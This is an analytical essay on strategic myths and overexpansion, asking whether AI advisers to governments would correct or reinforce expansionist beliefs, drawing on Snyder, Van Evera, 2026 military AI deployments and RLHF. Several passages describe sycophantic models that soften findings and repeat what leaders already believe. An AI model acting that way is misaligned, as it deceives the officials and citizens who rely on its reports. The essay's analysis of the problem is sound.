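# Would AI advisers correct or amplify a state's expansionist beliefs?

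## Strategic myths, overexpansion and the AI systems that now advise governments

Great powers have often taken on territory, client states and commitments until the burdens, including the resistance they provoked in other states, outweighed the gains. Political scientists call this overexpansion. Germany and Japan in the first half of the twentieth century are the extreme cases, and both ended under foreign occupation. One influential explanation is that overexpansion results from strategic myths. These are false or exaggerated claims that expansion is necessary, is safe or takes few resources, and people spread them because they serve some group or ruler.

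Governments now use AI systems in intelligence work and military planning. Here, an AI adviser is any such system whose analysis, forecasts or recommendations reach people who decide on policy or war. It could test a strategic myth against more evidence than any human staff has time to read, or it could restate the myth in better prose to people who already believe it. Which is more likely depends partly on the technology, but first on how strategic myths arise and why governments fail to get rid of them.

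### Snyder's theory of overexpansion

The best-known account of strategic myths is *Myths of Empire* (1991), by the American political scientist Jack Snyder. Snyder asks why advanced industrial states with a great deal to lose so often bring disaster on themselves, comparing Germany, Japan, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States at the height of their expansion. He looks for the answer mainly in domestic politics.

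The argument begins with groups that gain from expansion whether or not the country as a whole does, such as a navy that wants ships, firms that sell steel, or a ministry whose budget grows with the empire. The gains go to a few members while the burden is spread thinly across everyone else, so the groups have a reason to organise and most other people do not. The groups also tend to hold the relevant facts. An admiralty knows more about foreign fleets than a member of parliament does, and it can choose what to release. Kelly (2012), in *China & Snyder’s “Myths of Empire” (1)*, a blog commentary on the book, places these interests chiefly in heavy industry and the military, and suggests that "oligarchy" is a better word than "pluralism" where so few groups have influence.

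Such groups can rarely set policy alone, so they trade support, a practice called logrolling. Each backs the others' projects in return for backing of its own, and the state takes on more than any one group wanted. On Kelly's reading, none of them really wants a war, but their belligerent preferences combine into a harsher ideology than any would have chosen. This makes overexpansion hard to prevent by argument. If nobody in the coalition wants the war, telling each member that war would be ruinous may change very little. Each would have to give up its own project, which may look harmless by itself.

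The bargain needs a public justification, because taxpayers and conscripts will not make sacrifices to keep a shipyard busy. They may make them for national survival. Hence what Snyder calls the central myth of empire, the idea that only expansion can make the state secure. Three premises support it:

- Gains and losses are cumulative. Each conquest adds strength for the next, and the loss of one remote outpost can start a row of falling dominoes that ends at the capital.
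- The attacker has the advantage, so the cheapest defence is to strike early and far forward.
- Threats make other states more cooperative. The main enemy is a "paper tiger", implacable yet too irresolute to resist, and third parties will "bandwagon", that is, join the side that threatens them.

*Imperial Temptations* (Snyder 2003) divides the list more finely and adds the promise of an El Dorado, a territory whose resources will repay the cost of taking it. It also finds most of these ideas in the Bush administration's case for preventive war against Iraq. All of the premises omit or reverse the balance of power, the tendency of states to ally against whichever state most threatens them. They are also, at least in part, factual claims. Evidence can bear on how an enemy will react or what a province will yield, so it makes sense to ask whether a better analyst would help.

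In the last step, the myths outlast the bargain that produced them. People who began by repeating a claim for advantage come to believe it, and so does the wider public. Other leaders still doubt the claim, but their standing depends on it, and disowning it would break up their coalition. Snyder describes elites who became trapped in this way and in several cases lost power sooner because of it. An adviser's task differs between these two kinds of leader, because a sincere believer might welcome a correction, while a leader who depends on the myth politically already knows, or half knows, what the correction would be.

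Germany went through the whole sequence before 1914. Landowners wanted tariffs against Russian grain, while heavy industry and the navy wanted a battle fleet. The government gave both sides what they wanted and so came into conflict with Russia and Britain at the same time. Naval strategists argued that Britain would use its superiority at sea to cut off German trade, yet would not seriously contest a German attempt to catch up. When France, Russia and Britain drew together, German leaders tried to split them by threatening France over Morocco. Britain supported France, and the encirclement Germany feared tightened.

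Not every great power goes so far. Snyder points to Britain, which settled its disputes with France and Russia after a draining war in South Africa, and to the United States, which retrenched after Vietnam. Democracies feature prominently among the states that learned to pull back, though the Soviet Union also retreated when American reactions contradicted its theories. German and Japanese leaders kept expanding. Strategic myths can therefore be corrected, but under the theory much depends on who is in a position to correct them.

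Some scholars explain overexpansion without myths. Certain realists, who hold that states respond mainly to the distribution of power, argue that expansion can be a reasonable gamble for a state in a dangerous position. Where they are right, better advice would have changed little. It might have changed a lot in cases that fit psychological explanations, which attribute overexpansion to honest errors of perception that serve nobody's interest.

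### Why states evaluate their own policies badly

*Why States Believe Foolish Ideas* (Van Evera, 2002) argues that most states do not regularly test their own beliefs, for reasons that are more institutional than psychological. A state that did so would not keep a strategic myth for long. The paper extends to whole governments an idea from Aaron Wildavsky, a scholar of public administration, who first thought it was bad that organisations do not evaluate themselves and later wondered why they ever do.

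Evaluation leads to change, which threatens the jobs and status of people already in post. These incumbents dominate the organisation's decisions, including those about the evaluators. The people who would benefit from an honest assessment are harder to mobilise, since many of them are future clients of programmes that do not yet exist. Evaluators who want to keep their jobs therefore soften their findings. Competition partly limits this in private firms, because a firm that ignores too many problems goes under. Most government agencies face no such pressure.

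Van Evera adds a reason that requires no bad faith. If an internal study found fixable faults in a policy and then leaked, opponents would present those faults as proof that the policy cannot work. An agency head who fears such a leak never orders the study, and confines planning to people who favoured the policy from the start. As a result, no one asks hard questions about the policy during planning, when they would be most useful.

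Agencies suppress evaluators in different ways, depending on their power. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of the German navy before the First World War, censured and silenced officers who reassessed his strategic calculations. Japan's government dismissed and arrested analysts who warned against confrontation with the United States. Withholding information from evaluators also works. Before the British offensive at Passchendaele in 1917, General Douglas Haig hid from the cabinet the German army's real strength and his own intelligence staff's advice against the plan. In 1941, while ministers were debating war with the United States, Japan's high command refused to give them the figures on Japanese forces. A government can also drown out an unwelcome finding, as Germany did after 1918 by paying for hundreds of studies that denied its responsibility for the First World War.

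These cases show in some detail how suppression happens, but not how often, since Van Evera gathered them to illustrate the mechanism. The paper also mentions George Marshall, the American general who bluntly criticised his superiors several times and was still promoted, although his colleagues had expected him to be dismissed. Independent evaluation, meaning assessment of a policy by someone who neither runs it nor gains from its approval, is evidently difficult but possible.

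A language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply) is attractive as an adviser because it can't be arrested or passed over for promotion for giving unwelcome advice. But the officials who buy it, configure it and decide which documents it may read still have careers to protect, which could affect the advice it gives.

### What AI systems do for governments in late 2026

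Much of the public argument about military AI concerns its use on the battlefield, after the decision to fight. Strategic myths do most of their harm before that decision. It therefore helps to distinguish three kinds of work: targeting and logistics; intelligence summaries and wargames, which shape how leaders understand the situation; and advice on whether to fight at all.

#### Targeting and logistics

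The main American system here is the Maven Smart System, which uses software from Palantir. It merges data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up target selection. The US and Israeli war with Iran in 2026 has been its largest known test, and official accounts of its role have become more specific over the year. In March, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data but named none of them. He also said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. It was then unclear how far the military relied on Maven, and no one had confirmed whether AI played a part in the 28 February strike on a girls' school in Minab, which by Iran's count killed at least 168 people.

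By September, officials were advertising Maven's role. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI official, as saying that the system had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put the number of users at more than 100,000, up from about 50,000 in January. A month later the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, as Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. The strike and user figures come from officials with a programme to promote, at a conference where Mazol also argued for new funding for secure data centres. They measure speed and volume, not whether the targets were the right ones or whether hitting them advanced the aims of the war.

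*Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Maven's work now extends to logistics, military readiness and budgeting. These uses are closer to Snyder's subject than targeting is. Stanley acknowledged in September that the department had underestimated how long wars would last, and said it was now trying to work out what supplies a fight of 90, 120 or 180 days would require. The belief that a war will be short and cheap is common in strategic myths. A realistic estimate of when ammunition would run out can provide evidence against that belief if it reaches someone who is still deciding whether to fight.

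Other militaries use AI for similar work. Chatham House reports that both sides in Ukraine use it to process data and select targets, and that NATO acquired its own version of Maven in 2025. Israel has reportedly used AI to identify possible targets in Gaza, though its armed forces say their information systems are merely tools for analysts.

#### Intelligence summaries, office work and wargames

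Maven also does some of the work of an intelligence staff. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) lists "complex intelligence fusion" among Maven's functions, which means combining reports from many sources into a single picture. Any such picture leaves things out, and a commander who sees only the result cannot easily tell what is missing.

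GenAI.mil has many more users. It is a portal, open since December 2025, through which American service members, civilian defence staff and contractors can use commercial language models. Google's Gemini was available first, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reports Mazol's figures that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel have used the portal and about half a million use generative AI more or less daily. At the start of the second Trump administration, roughly 80,000 used such tools at all. The counts are not entirely consistent, because *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) cites a senior official's weekly figure that is larger than Mazol's total. By either count, more than half the department has tried the portal.

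Most of this is ordinary office work, though some of it is politically important. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials recommending GenAI.mil for the reports that the department must submit to Congress. Legislators are among the few outsiders with the power to evaluate defence policy, and they depend heavily on what the department tells them. A model may make those reports quicker to write, but the department still controls the underlying information.

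*The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the portal's version of ChatGPT handles controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but below secret. Mazol said in September that the department would extend the most advanced models to its secret and top-secret networks and to its most restricted programmes. That would put them where staff prepare war plans and intelligence assessments.

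Wargames, in which people or programs play the opposing sides of an imagined conflict, are a natural use for language models and could expose a bad plan before anyone carries it out. The officials whom Harper and Vincent quote do not mention wargames, and it is hard for outsiders to tell how much AI-assisted games now influence American planning.

#### Advice on whether to fight

Very little is publicly known about this use. The official statements described above concern how American forces fought in Iran and do not mention whether anyone consulted a model about the decision to attack.

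That silence is weak evidence either way. Leaders deliberate about war in small groups and in secret, and AI advice is most likely to reach them informally, leaving few traces. If an aide asks a chatbot to condense forty pages of intelligence into one page for a minister, the minister has an AI adviser that nobody decided to appoint. Half a million people use these tools almost every day, so some such summaries have probably already reached senior officials, though no published document confirms it.

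Outsiders can also see less than they once could. An executive order in September required federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", so the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, though the new name marks no technical advance. Vincent found in November that the office's redesigned website named only its two most senior officials, and that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs the Maven programme. Nearly all of the available evidence comes from the United States and its partners, so it offers little guide to practice in more closed states. This is a serious gap because Snyder's worst cases, imperial Germany and Japan, were states whose rulers could silence their critics.

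### Four conditions for a correcting adviser

An AI adviser can weaken a strategic myth only if it judges well, its inputs are sound, it reports what it concludes, and someone with power acts on its advice. If each of these four conditions held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). They are unlikely to be independent, because a ruler who would ignore an unwelcome forecast is also likely to influence which company supplies the AI and what data it receives.

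An AI adviser judges well if it estimates better than the existing staff how an adversary will respond, who will join the other side and what the campaign will cost. Skill at sorting images or drafting memos doesn't show that it can do this. This ability is hard to test because major wars are rare, the participants hide their strength and intentions, and nobody finds out what would have happened under the policy the government rejected.

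Sound inputs matter because even an excellent analyst, given only Haig's version of the facts in 1917, would have had little reason to object to his offensive. This danger is called capture, in which an agency with a stake in an adviser's conclusions controls its data, instructions or audience. Governments and AI companies have already had disputes over the instructions. A subtler problem is the official narrative, the account of events and national aims that a government promotes through media, schools and doctrine. A model trained on text full of that narrative may repeat it even if no one instructs it to.

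An adviser might also reach a sound estimate but not report it. After a model has learned from bulk text, its developers tune it on human or automated feedback, a stage known as post-training. If that feedback rewards agreeable answers, the model can become sycophantic, favouring what the user already believes or wants over what the evidence supports. Van Evera's timid evaluators soften their findings because they fear for their jobs, but a sycophantic model would do so without any threat. A minister might take its agreement for a neutral second opinion, in which case the adviser would strengthen the myth rather than correct it.

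The last condition concerns the officials who receive the advice. They can rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, which is called automation bias, or reject it even when it is more reliable than the alternative, which is called algorithm aversion. A leader may also understand the advice but not want it. In 1941 Colonel Iwakuro Hideo returned to Tokyo from a fact-finding mission to the United States and correctly reported that American industry was vastly superior to Japan's. According to Van Evera, Sugiyama Gen, Japan's chief of staff, burned the report because its findings conflicted with what the state had already decided.

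## The view that AI advisers would puncture strategic myths

People who expect AI to correct strategic myths argue that a capable AI adviser would weaken three obstacles that stop human institutions from doing so. Evaluators fear for their careers, ministries withhold information, and the citizens who pay for expansion seldom have their own analysts.

No single author makes this argument, but three works together provide most of a reply to the pessimism in Snyder's theory. *Design sketches* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three tools meant to give people a more accurate picture of their situation. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, argues that trusted AI advisers could help humanity recognise catastrophic risks and agree on a response. Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell, two retired officers at the US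 Army's staff college, propose a "Chief Skeptic" for military planners in *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026), published in Small Wars Journal. Only Woolley and McConnell write mainly about war, and none of the three works discusses Snyder.

### An adviser without a career

The argument's first premise is that an AI lacks the motives that make Van Evera's evaluators timid, because it has no promotion to seek, no budget to defend and no loyalty to a branch of the armed forces. Woolley and McConnell therefore want an "incorruptible" partner whose main function is to raise doubts.

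Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, rejects the optimists' conclusion but states this part of their case well. Revenge, fear and frustration have all driven states into reckless wars, and a machine carries no historical grievance and feels no pressure to agree with the group. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”?*, introduce a collection of articles on AI and the decision to go to war. One of the articles suggests that AI could offset commanders' stress and fatigue, help them picture a situation and narrow down the courses of action they must consider. It leaves open whether these benefits would outweigh the risks.

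The main objection is that an AI without interests of its own may still serve the interests of whoever built or deployed it. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) raised this objection in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, after leading a group of experts through an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They thought an AI assistant could challenge leaders' assumptions and stop them fixating on the first option they heard. But a system tends to reflect its developers' assumptions, even unintentionally, and the agencies with the most money will probably build the best systems. If the Pentagon owns the most capable adviser, military views may gain influence in a crisis.

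An adviser with no stake in the outcome might serve its owner more faithfully than a human would. George Marshall contradicted his superiors, and Colonel Iwakuro brought Tokyo a report it did not want. Both had professional standards that their superiors had not set. A model gets its standards from its developers and its instructions from the agency that deploys it. Having no career to protect does not make a model willing to disagree either. Defense One (2026) cites a Princeton paper in which a popular chatbot's default behaviour made users more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

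Goldhaber accepts much of this. The essay's reasons for scepticism include flattery, bias introduced by AI companies, and "truth-washing", in which groups falsely advertise their systems as truthful. The argument therefore applies only to an adviser that consistently uses reliable methods for finding out what is true, and that reasons from foundations other people and advisers share, so that they can trust it too. Evaluations, audits and common institutions would have to ensure both. Goldhaber also opposes building an adviser to promote a chosen policy, because people would stop trusting it if its answer were fixed in advance. Forethought similarly wants trust to depend on a published record of where a system performs well and badly.

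This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the case depend on the institutions around the AI rather than on the AI's lack of ambition. It also works less well for classified advisers. A navy's adviser may have no public record, and a good record on elections or oil prices would not reveal that someone had changed its instructions for one question about the fleet.

### Testing a claim against its rivals

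The second premise is that an AI could compare a commander's favoured plan with rival hypotheses and many past cases within hours. A human staff under a deadline usually just develops that plan.

The Chief Skeptic would combine two existing methods. One is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists several explanations, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and looks for the one that best fits all the evidence, especially the items that are hard to explain. The other method comes from Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting and requires people to replace words such as "likely" with numbers and track how accurate their forecasts are. Before the *Challenger* shuttle launch, for example, the program would have prompted managers to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure given the temperature data on the rocket's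 seals.

Forethought describes in more detail how two such tools might work. In the first, a forecasting tool, a user types an ordinary question and the system turns it into several precise questions whose answers can later be checked against events. For each one, it finds sets of comparable past cases (reference classes), searches for other relevant information, and gives probabilities. It also explains how the precise question may differ from the one the user had in mind. The second tool explores scenarios by having AI models play the main actors while a "game master" program judges the effects of their moves. After hundreds of runs, the system reports where the outcomes diverged. Forethought thinks that basic versions of both tools are already feasible and that current AI forecasts about as well as strong human forecasters.

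Military planners have already tried something similar. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, describes planners at US Forces Japan using Anthropic's Claude, through Maven, while they redesigned the command's campaign plan. The models kept producing tidy accounts of the command's purpose, but each failed somewhere, usually by subordinating one of the command's roles to another. Because new accounts took little effort, the planners could generate several and study where each one failed. They eventually advised the commander to accept three separate roles instead of forcing them into one scheme. This is one participant's report from a peacetime headquarters, not from a cabinet considering war, but it shows the mechanism that the optimists have in mind. Denzel also warns that a staff can now brief a coherent plan before anyone has made the hard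 choices.

### A worked example: "one blow will bring the regime down"

Suppose a defence minister tells the cabinet that a week of air strikes will topple a hostile government. The claim combines two of Snyder's premises, the attacker's advantage and the paper tiger. An honest adviser would first make the claim precise. "Topple" could mean that the leader dies, that a rival inside the same system takes over, or that the whole system collapses. The claim also needs a deadline, because without one it can never be proved wrong.

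Next come the base rates, that is, how often similar attempts have succeeded. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as similar. In Libya in 2011, Gaddafi faced an armed uprising on the ground as well as NATO aircraft, so counting Libya as a success for air strikes alone would flatter the minister's plan. The adviser should also look for confident predictions that failed:

- In 2013, US Central Command's plans assumed that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, recalls serving on an internal team that challenged the assumption. Assad held on until December 2024.
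- In 2022, as Renic notes, Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly.
- In 2026, according to Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, President Trump was certain that Iran's government would collapse before it could close the Strait of Hormuz.

These three cases cannot be used to estimate a success rate, because they were chosen as failures. An estimate would have to include every comparable attempt. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 100 such attempts and the government fell in 10 of them. The odds of success are then 1 to 9. Intelligence now reports large protests in the capital. If such protests are twice as likely when the government is about to fall as when it will survive, the odds rise to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. To justify the minister's being 90% sure, the evidence would have to be 81 times as likely before a collapse as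 when the government survives. The cabinet can dispute any of these figures more easily than it can dispute the minister's confidence.

The adviser would then set the evidence against rival explanations, as Heuer's method requires. For this imaginary case the result might look like this:

| Evidence | The government is brittle | It is unpopular, but its security forces are loyal | A foreign attack would rally the public behind it |
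|---|---|---|---|
| Large protests in the capital | Expected | Expected | Possible |
| Exiles promise that the army will defect | Expected | Expected, since exiles want help | Expected, since exiles want help |
| No unit has refused an order to fire on crowds | Surprising | Expected | Tells us little |
| Protest leaders condemned an earlier foreign strike | Somewhat surprising | Tells us little | Expected |

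The minister would probably open with the protests and the exiles, but both fit all three explanations fairly well. The less dramatic evidence in the last two rows is more useful for telling the explanations apart, and it counts against the plan.

The word "blow" still contains several unstated assumptions. It assumes that the strikes will reach the people who hold the government together, that no deputy is ready to replace them, and that the security forces will split when attacked instead of uniting. It also assumes that the enemy will not retaliate first, and the prediction about Hormuz was wrong on this point. Even if all these assumptions hold, the adviser should separately estimate what would follow. Renic points out that NATO's military victory in Libya was never in doubt, and that the country then disintegrated politically. Gerber lists similar failures in planning for Iraq in 2003,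 when the Americans overestimated Iraqi security forces and did not foresee that purging members of Saddam Hussein's party could feed an insurgency. The cabinet would also want to know what the government would do if the regime survived the first week.

Brenner, a former inspector general of the US National Security Agency, doubts that past cases can be relied on this heavily. In 1962 American spy planes did not fly over Cuba for 38 days. Lacking photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had placed no offensive missiles there, partly because it had never done such a thing before. Brenner thinks a system trained on history would tend to make the same mistake. Renic adds that morale, will and luck are hard to measure, and that American leaders in Vietnam relied on statistics that were often wrong or irrelevant while neglecting the country's history and culture.

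Forethought concedes that base rates often help least on the questions that matter most. It wants the software to warn users about questions on which its record is weak, and it compares the tool with intuition and pundit commentary rather than with perfect foresight. The Cuban case also partly supports the optimists. If no aircraft has flown over the area, a lack of photographs is about equally likely whether or not the missiles are there, and a table like the one above would have made that clear. Renic's deeper worry, that calculation will crowd out the question of what a war is for, is harder to answer, because an adviser can set out several definitions of success but the cabinet still has to choose one.

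Woolley and McConnell overstate what their method can do. They write that their program would have "systematically dismantled" the case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, by making policymakers consider that Saddam Hussein was bluffing. That claim relies on hindsight. In 2002, the failure to find weapons could also be explained by Iraq hiding them well. By their own account, policymakers first decided to confront Iraq and then used intelligence to justify it, so a better analytical method would have come too late. They report no trial of the Chief Skeptic, on historical cases or with real planners.

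A reader with experience of scenario planning raised a different objection under Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, a shorter version of the proposal. The reader argued that much of the value of scenario planning comes from putting the relevant people in a room and making them think about the future. If software does the work, decision-makers may lose the skill and accept a short list of options. The reader did not consider this fatal, and the example of Denzel's planners, who left the drafting to the model but looked for the failures themselves, suggests one way round it.

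### A second opinion that costs little

In Snyder's theory, an admiralty is powerful partly because nobody else has the means to check what it says about foreign fleets. The third premise is that AI makes such claims easy to check. Forethought's remaining tool would automate open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information. A reader could click on a politician's statement and receive a report on the speaker's likely incentives and on what the statement leaves out. If many people had such reports, and knew that others had them, it would be harder to exploit private knowledge or manipulate a public narrative.

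*6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, an essay by Ozzie Gooen, who builds forecasting and decision tools, gives one reason this could work. Gooen says the analysts and forecasters his circle trusts most rely mainly on public information. Their advantage is careful work, which software can imitate. If so, a ministry's monopoly on expertise depends partly on having staff with time to do the analysis, and a finance ministry that doubts the navy's threat estimate could use AI to produce its own the same day.

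Secrecy makes it harder for AI to correct strategic myths. No outside analyst could have worked out from newspapers what General Haig was hiding from the British cabinet in 1917. Forethought admits that information is often most hidden where analysis would be most valuable, and that better public analysis would give governments another reason to release facts selectively. Using AI inside government does not automatically solve this. CSIS's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into the Next National Security Council* proposes AI scenarios to stress-test American foreign policy, but the policy options would draw on data that each agency supplies. If an agency chose that data selectively, the AI's opinion would not be independent of the agency's own.

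Forethought replies that the tool would probably still help because there is so much room to improve on today's use of public information, though it says it is not confident. How far this is true depends on the myth. Published figures could have supported much of Iwakuro's warning about American industry, but they could not have revealed the state of Japan's own forces. Secret files probably help less than the officials who hold them suggest in judging whether an enemy will give in or gain allies, because nobody has a document that settles either question.

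Competition inside government may also weaken the monopoly. Erskine and Miller expect rival agencies to build their own systems, so that a president could receive conflicting AI assessments in a crisis. They present this as a problem, which it would be during a nuclear alert, but when a cabinet has months to debate a war, disagreement between systems is a useful sign that the question is open. Brenner also expects competing systems, and warns that if they did agree, the consensus would make a surprise more likely.

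### Analysis for the people who pay

The last premise extends the argument beyond the executive, first to legislators. Casey Burgat, writing for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, attributes Congress's dependence on the agencies it oversees to a lack of resources. Funding for the four House committees concerned with foreign and military affairs had stayed roughly flat since 2001, while funding for the Defense and State departments grew by over 60%. The National Interest's *Congress Can Do Far More to Oversee America’s Foreign Wars* adds that the 1991 Gulf War produced more hearings than the Iraq War did in the Congress of 2007–09, and that members increasingly hear one-sided information. Committees with few staff have the most to gain from an AI analyst they can afford.

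Citizens are also poorly organised. Econlib's *AI vs the Rent Seekers* applies the economist Mancur Olson's theory of small, well-organised interest groups to German tax consultants, who profit from complicated law and lobby to keep it complicated. If AI handles the tax code cheaply, the consultants earn less and have less to spend on lobbying. This mechanism only partly applies to war, because AI might expose a steelmaker's weak argument for a battle fleet, but the steelmaker would still profit from the fleet and could still pay lobbyists.

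Better information may therefore change little unless people can act on it together. Peixoto (2025), in *The Algorithmic Hand*, imagines AI systems that identify when pressure on a legislature would matter most, show each contributor what others are doing, and find unlikely allies, such as food-justice groups and anti-waste environmentalists for a temporary campaign on farm subsidies. Similar systems could support logrolling against expansion, by helping exporters who fear losing a market, taxpayers, and the families of conscripts back one another against a war that each opposes for different reasons. Peixoto calls these applications speculative and says none exists at scale.

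Goldhaber describes another route, a "preference cascade". Everyone has a truthful adviser, learns from it that a policy would harm them, and realises that other people's advisers have probably told them the same. Private doubts then become public opposition. Goldhaber's example is a race to build superintelligent AI, but the same process could apply to a war that most people privately doubt. The scenario assumes that developers have largely stopped AI advisers from flattering their users.

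Organised interests can use these tools too. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) argues that people will differ in whether they have AI agents, how good the agents are and how many they can run. It argues that these differences create new imbalances of power because agents act for their owners and compete directly with one another. Peixoto expects that those threatened by public coordination will deploy similar tools first and more effectively. Forethought worries that those who buy more computing power will get better foresight and use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

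The optimists' answer is wide distribution. Forethought thinks its tools are most likely to do good if many people have them. It judges their overall effect to be positive, but says that judgement is open to revision. Peixoto and the Econlib article both add that people will still have to do the political work. A first competent analysis also probably helps a committee that had none more than an extra one helps a ministry with hundreds, which favours the optimists. This advantage matters most when the dispute is over whether a claim is true, and less when the side with more messages and money wins.

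Gooen concedes that major decisions go wrong more often because of conflicts of interest or ideological stubbornness than because of a lack of intelligence, and that someone has often already recommended the right course. This concession weakens the optimists' case more than any other. Central Command's planners in 2013 had heard that Assad might survive and acknowledged the possibility, but they had no order to plan for it and no incentive to complicate their work.

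Forethought notes that an organisation adopts a tool like an AI adviser only when a person or group inside it stands to benefit and will risk their reputation on it. In a state like imperial Germany, that sponsor might have been a treasury facing the bill for the fleet, or an army losing money to the navy. Either could have had good reason to commission a rigorous test of the admirals' claims, but much less reason to commission a test of its own.

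## The view that AI advisers would reinforce what leaders already believe

An AI system learns from data and feedback, and inside a government both often come from the officials whose beliefs need checking. People who expect AI to amplify strategic myths argue that such a system will therefore repeat a ruling group's opinions back to it in a form that looks like independent evidence. Some blame the data that governments collect about themselves, while others blame the training that makes chatbots agreeable.

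### "Spirals of Delusion"

The political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace gave an early statement of this view in *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. They consider AI a trap for dictators who hope to learn what people think from surveillance data without risking free elections, contrary to the common belief that AI helps such rulers.

The essay treats governments and machine learning as similar systems that act, observe the result and adjust. A machine-learning system makes a guess, receives a score from its objective function (a mathematical measure of success) and changes its next guess. A government adopts a policy and tries to find out whether it worked. In a democracy, votes, a legal opposition and a free press provide much of this information, though imperfectly. An autocrat suppresses them for the sake of stability and loses that information. The essay suggests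 that President Putin misjudged Ukrainian morale and Russia's military strength when he decided to invade Ukraine.

Autocrats have long relied on statistics, which their officials have long falsified. China promoted local officials whose regional economies grew quickly, so many officials manipulated the growth figures. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system for reporting new diseases, but local authorities did not use it when a similar illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019. They punished the doctor who first reported the outbreak and kept repeating that there were no new cases until important local political meetings had ended, so a model trained on their reports would have wrongly indicated that Wuhan had no epidemic.

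Machine learning makes the problem worse because its outputs affect its later inputs. If software sends more police to a district with many arrests, the police make more arrests there, and the new data seem to confirm the original decision. Software that deletes online complaints also deletes warnings the leadership might have found useful. The leader's ideology also influences what officials ask the software to maximise and how they interpret its results.

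Ordinary testing might not reveal the error. Suppose a ministry wants to know whether the people of a neighbouring province would welcome annexation, and asks its agents in 100 districts. In truth, 30 districts would welcome it and 70 would resist. The agents know which answer the capital prefers, so half of those in hostile districts falsely report that people would welcome annexation, and the ministry receives 65 favourable reports. Its analysts train a model on 80 of the reports and test it on the other 20. The model does well because the test reports are skewed in the same way. The minister then hears that a validated model predicts support in about two-thirds of the districts.

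Farrell and colleagues say little about war, but they warn that AI could amplify nationalist biases and so strengthen factions that want to conquer territory. They also advise Western governments not to feed false data to a rival's systems, since democracies would also suffer from the rival's worst decisions.

They expect democracies to cope better because their citizens can see bias and object to it. If hiring software discriminates against a racial group, its members can protest with some chance of success. In an autocracy, officials and algorithms may share the same prejudices, and outsiders who point this out take a serious risk.

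### The democratic advantage after the Iran war

Later evidence supports the essay's claims about autocracies better than its claims about democracies. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) describes a Chinese military that hopes data and prediction will make up for its lack of modern combat experience, while subordinates filter intelligence to suit the leadership. This account is an outside analyst's description, not a measurement, but it closely matches the essay's mechanism.

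The United States had an opposition, a free press and regular elections before the 2026 war with Iran, but none of them corrected President Trump's belief that Iran's government would quickly collapse. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Behind every overconfident leader might be a 'rational sycophant'* (2026) quotes Robert Axelrod, a political scientist known for work on the prisoner's dilemma, as saying that the current presidents of Russia and the United States both reward advisers who agree with them and punish those who do not. Axelrod thinks this probably contributed to unwarranted optimism about the attacks on Ukraine and Iran. This is one scholar's judgement about human advisers and does not show that AI misled either president, but it weakens the claim that elected leaders receive much better advice than autocrats do.

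The hiring example suggests why democratic correction might fail here. Job applicants who are unfairly rejected know they have lost something and can complain. Before a war, the estimate of the enemy's weakness is usually secret, and it has not yet hurt anyone. Voters learn about the mistake when they see the casualties and the bills. In Snyder's account, Britain and the United States likewise pulled back after costly wars. Democracy may therefore be better at limiting overexpansion than at preventing it.

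Autocrats can also discover some of their mistakes. Farrell and colleagues note that Xi Jinping long presented China's campaign against rural poverty as a victory for big data and AI, and later acknowledged that some officials had moved villagers into urban apartments to improve the figures. Xi could discover that error because the villagers became poor again. But a leader who misjudges a rival's resolve gets no such evidence until someone acts on the false belief.

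The technology has also changed since the essay appeared, shortly before ChatGPT. The essay deals mainly with software trained on a state's own records. A language model learns from text written all over the world, so it may contain facts that a ministry's files leave out. That text includes the output of state media, so the model can still pick up official narratives. An agency that favours a war could also amplify expansionist beliefs by gaining control of the model. Even without these two problems, a model may agree with a minister because its training rewarded agreement.

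### How training on approval produces agreement

Post-training often uses reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model writes several answers to a question, and people rank them. A second model learns to predict those rankings. Developers then tune the first model to produce answers the second one scores highly. This rewards whatever the raters like, and people tend to like being told they are right.

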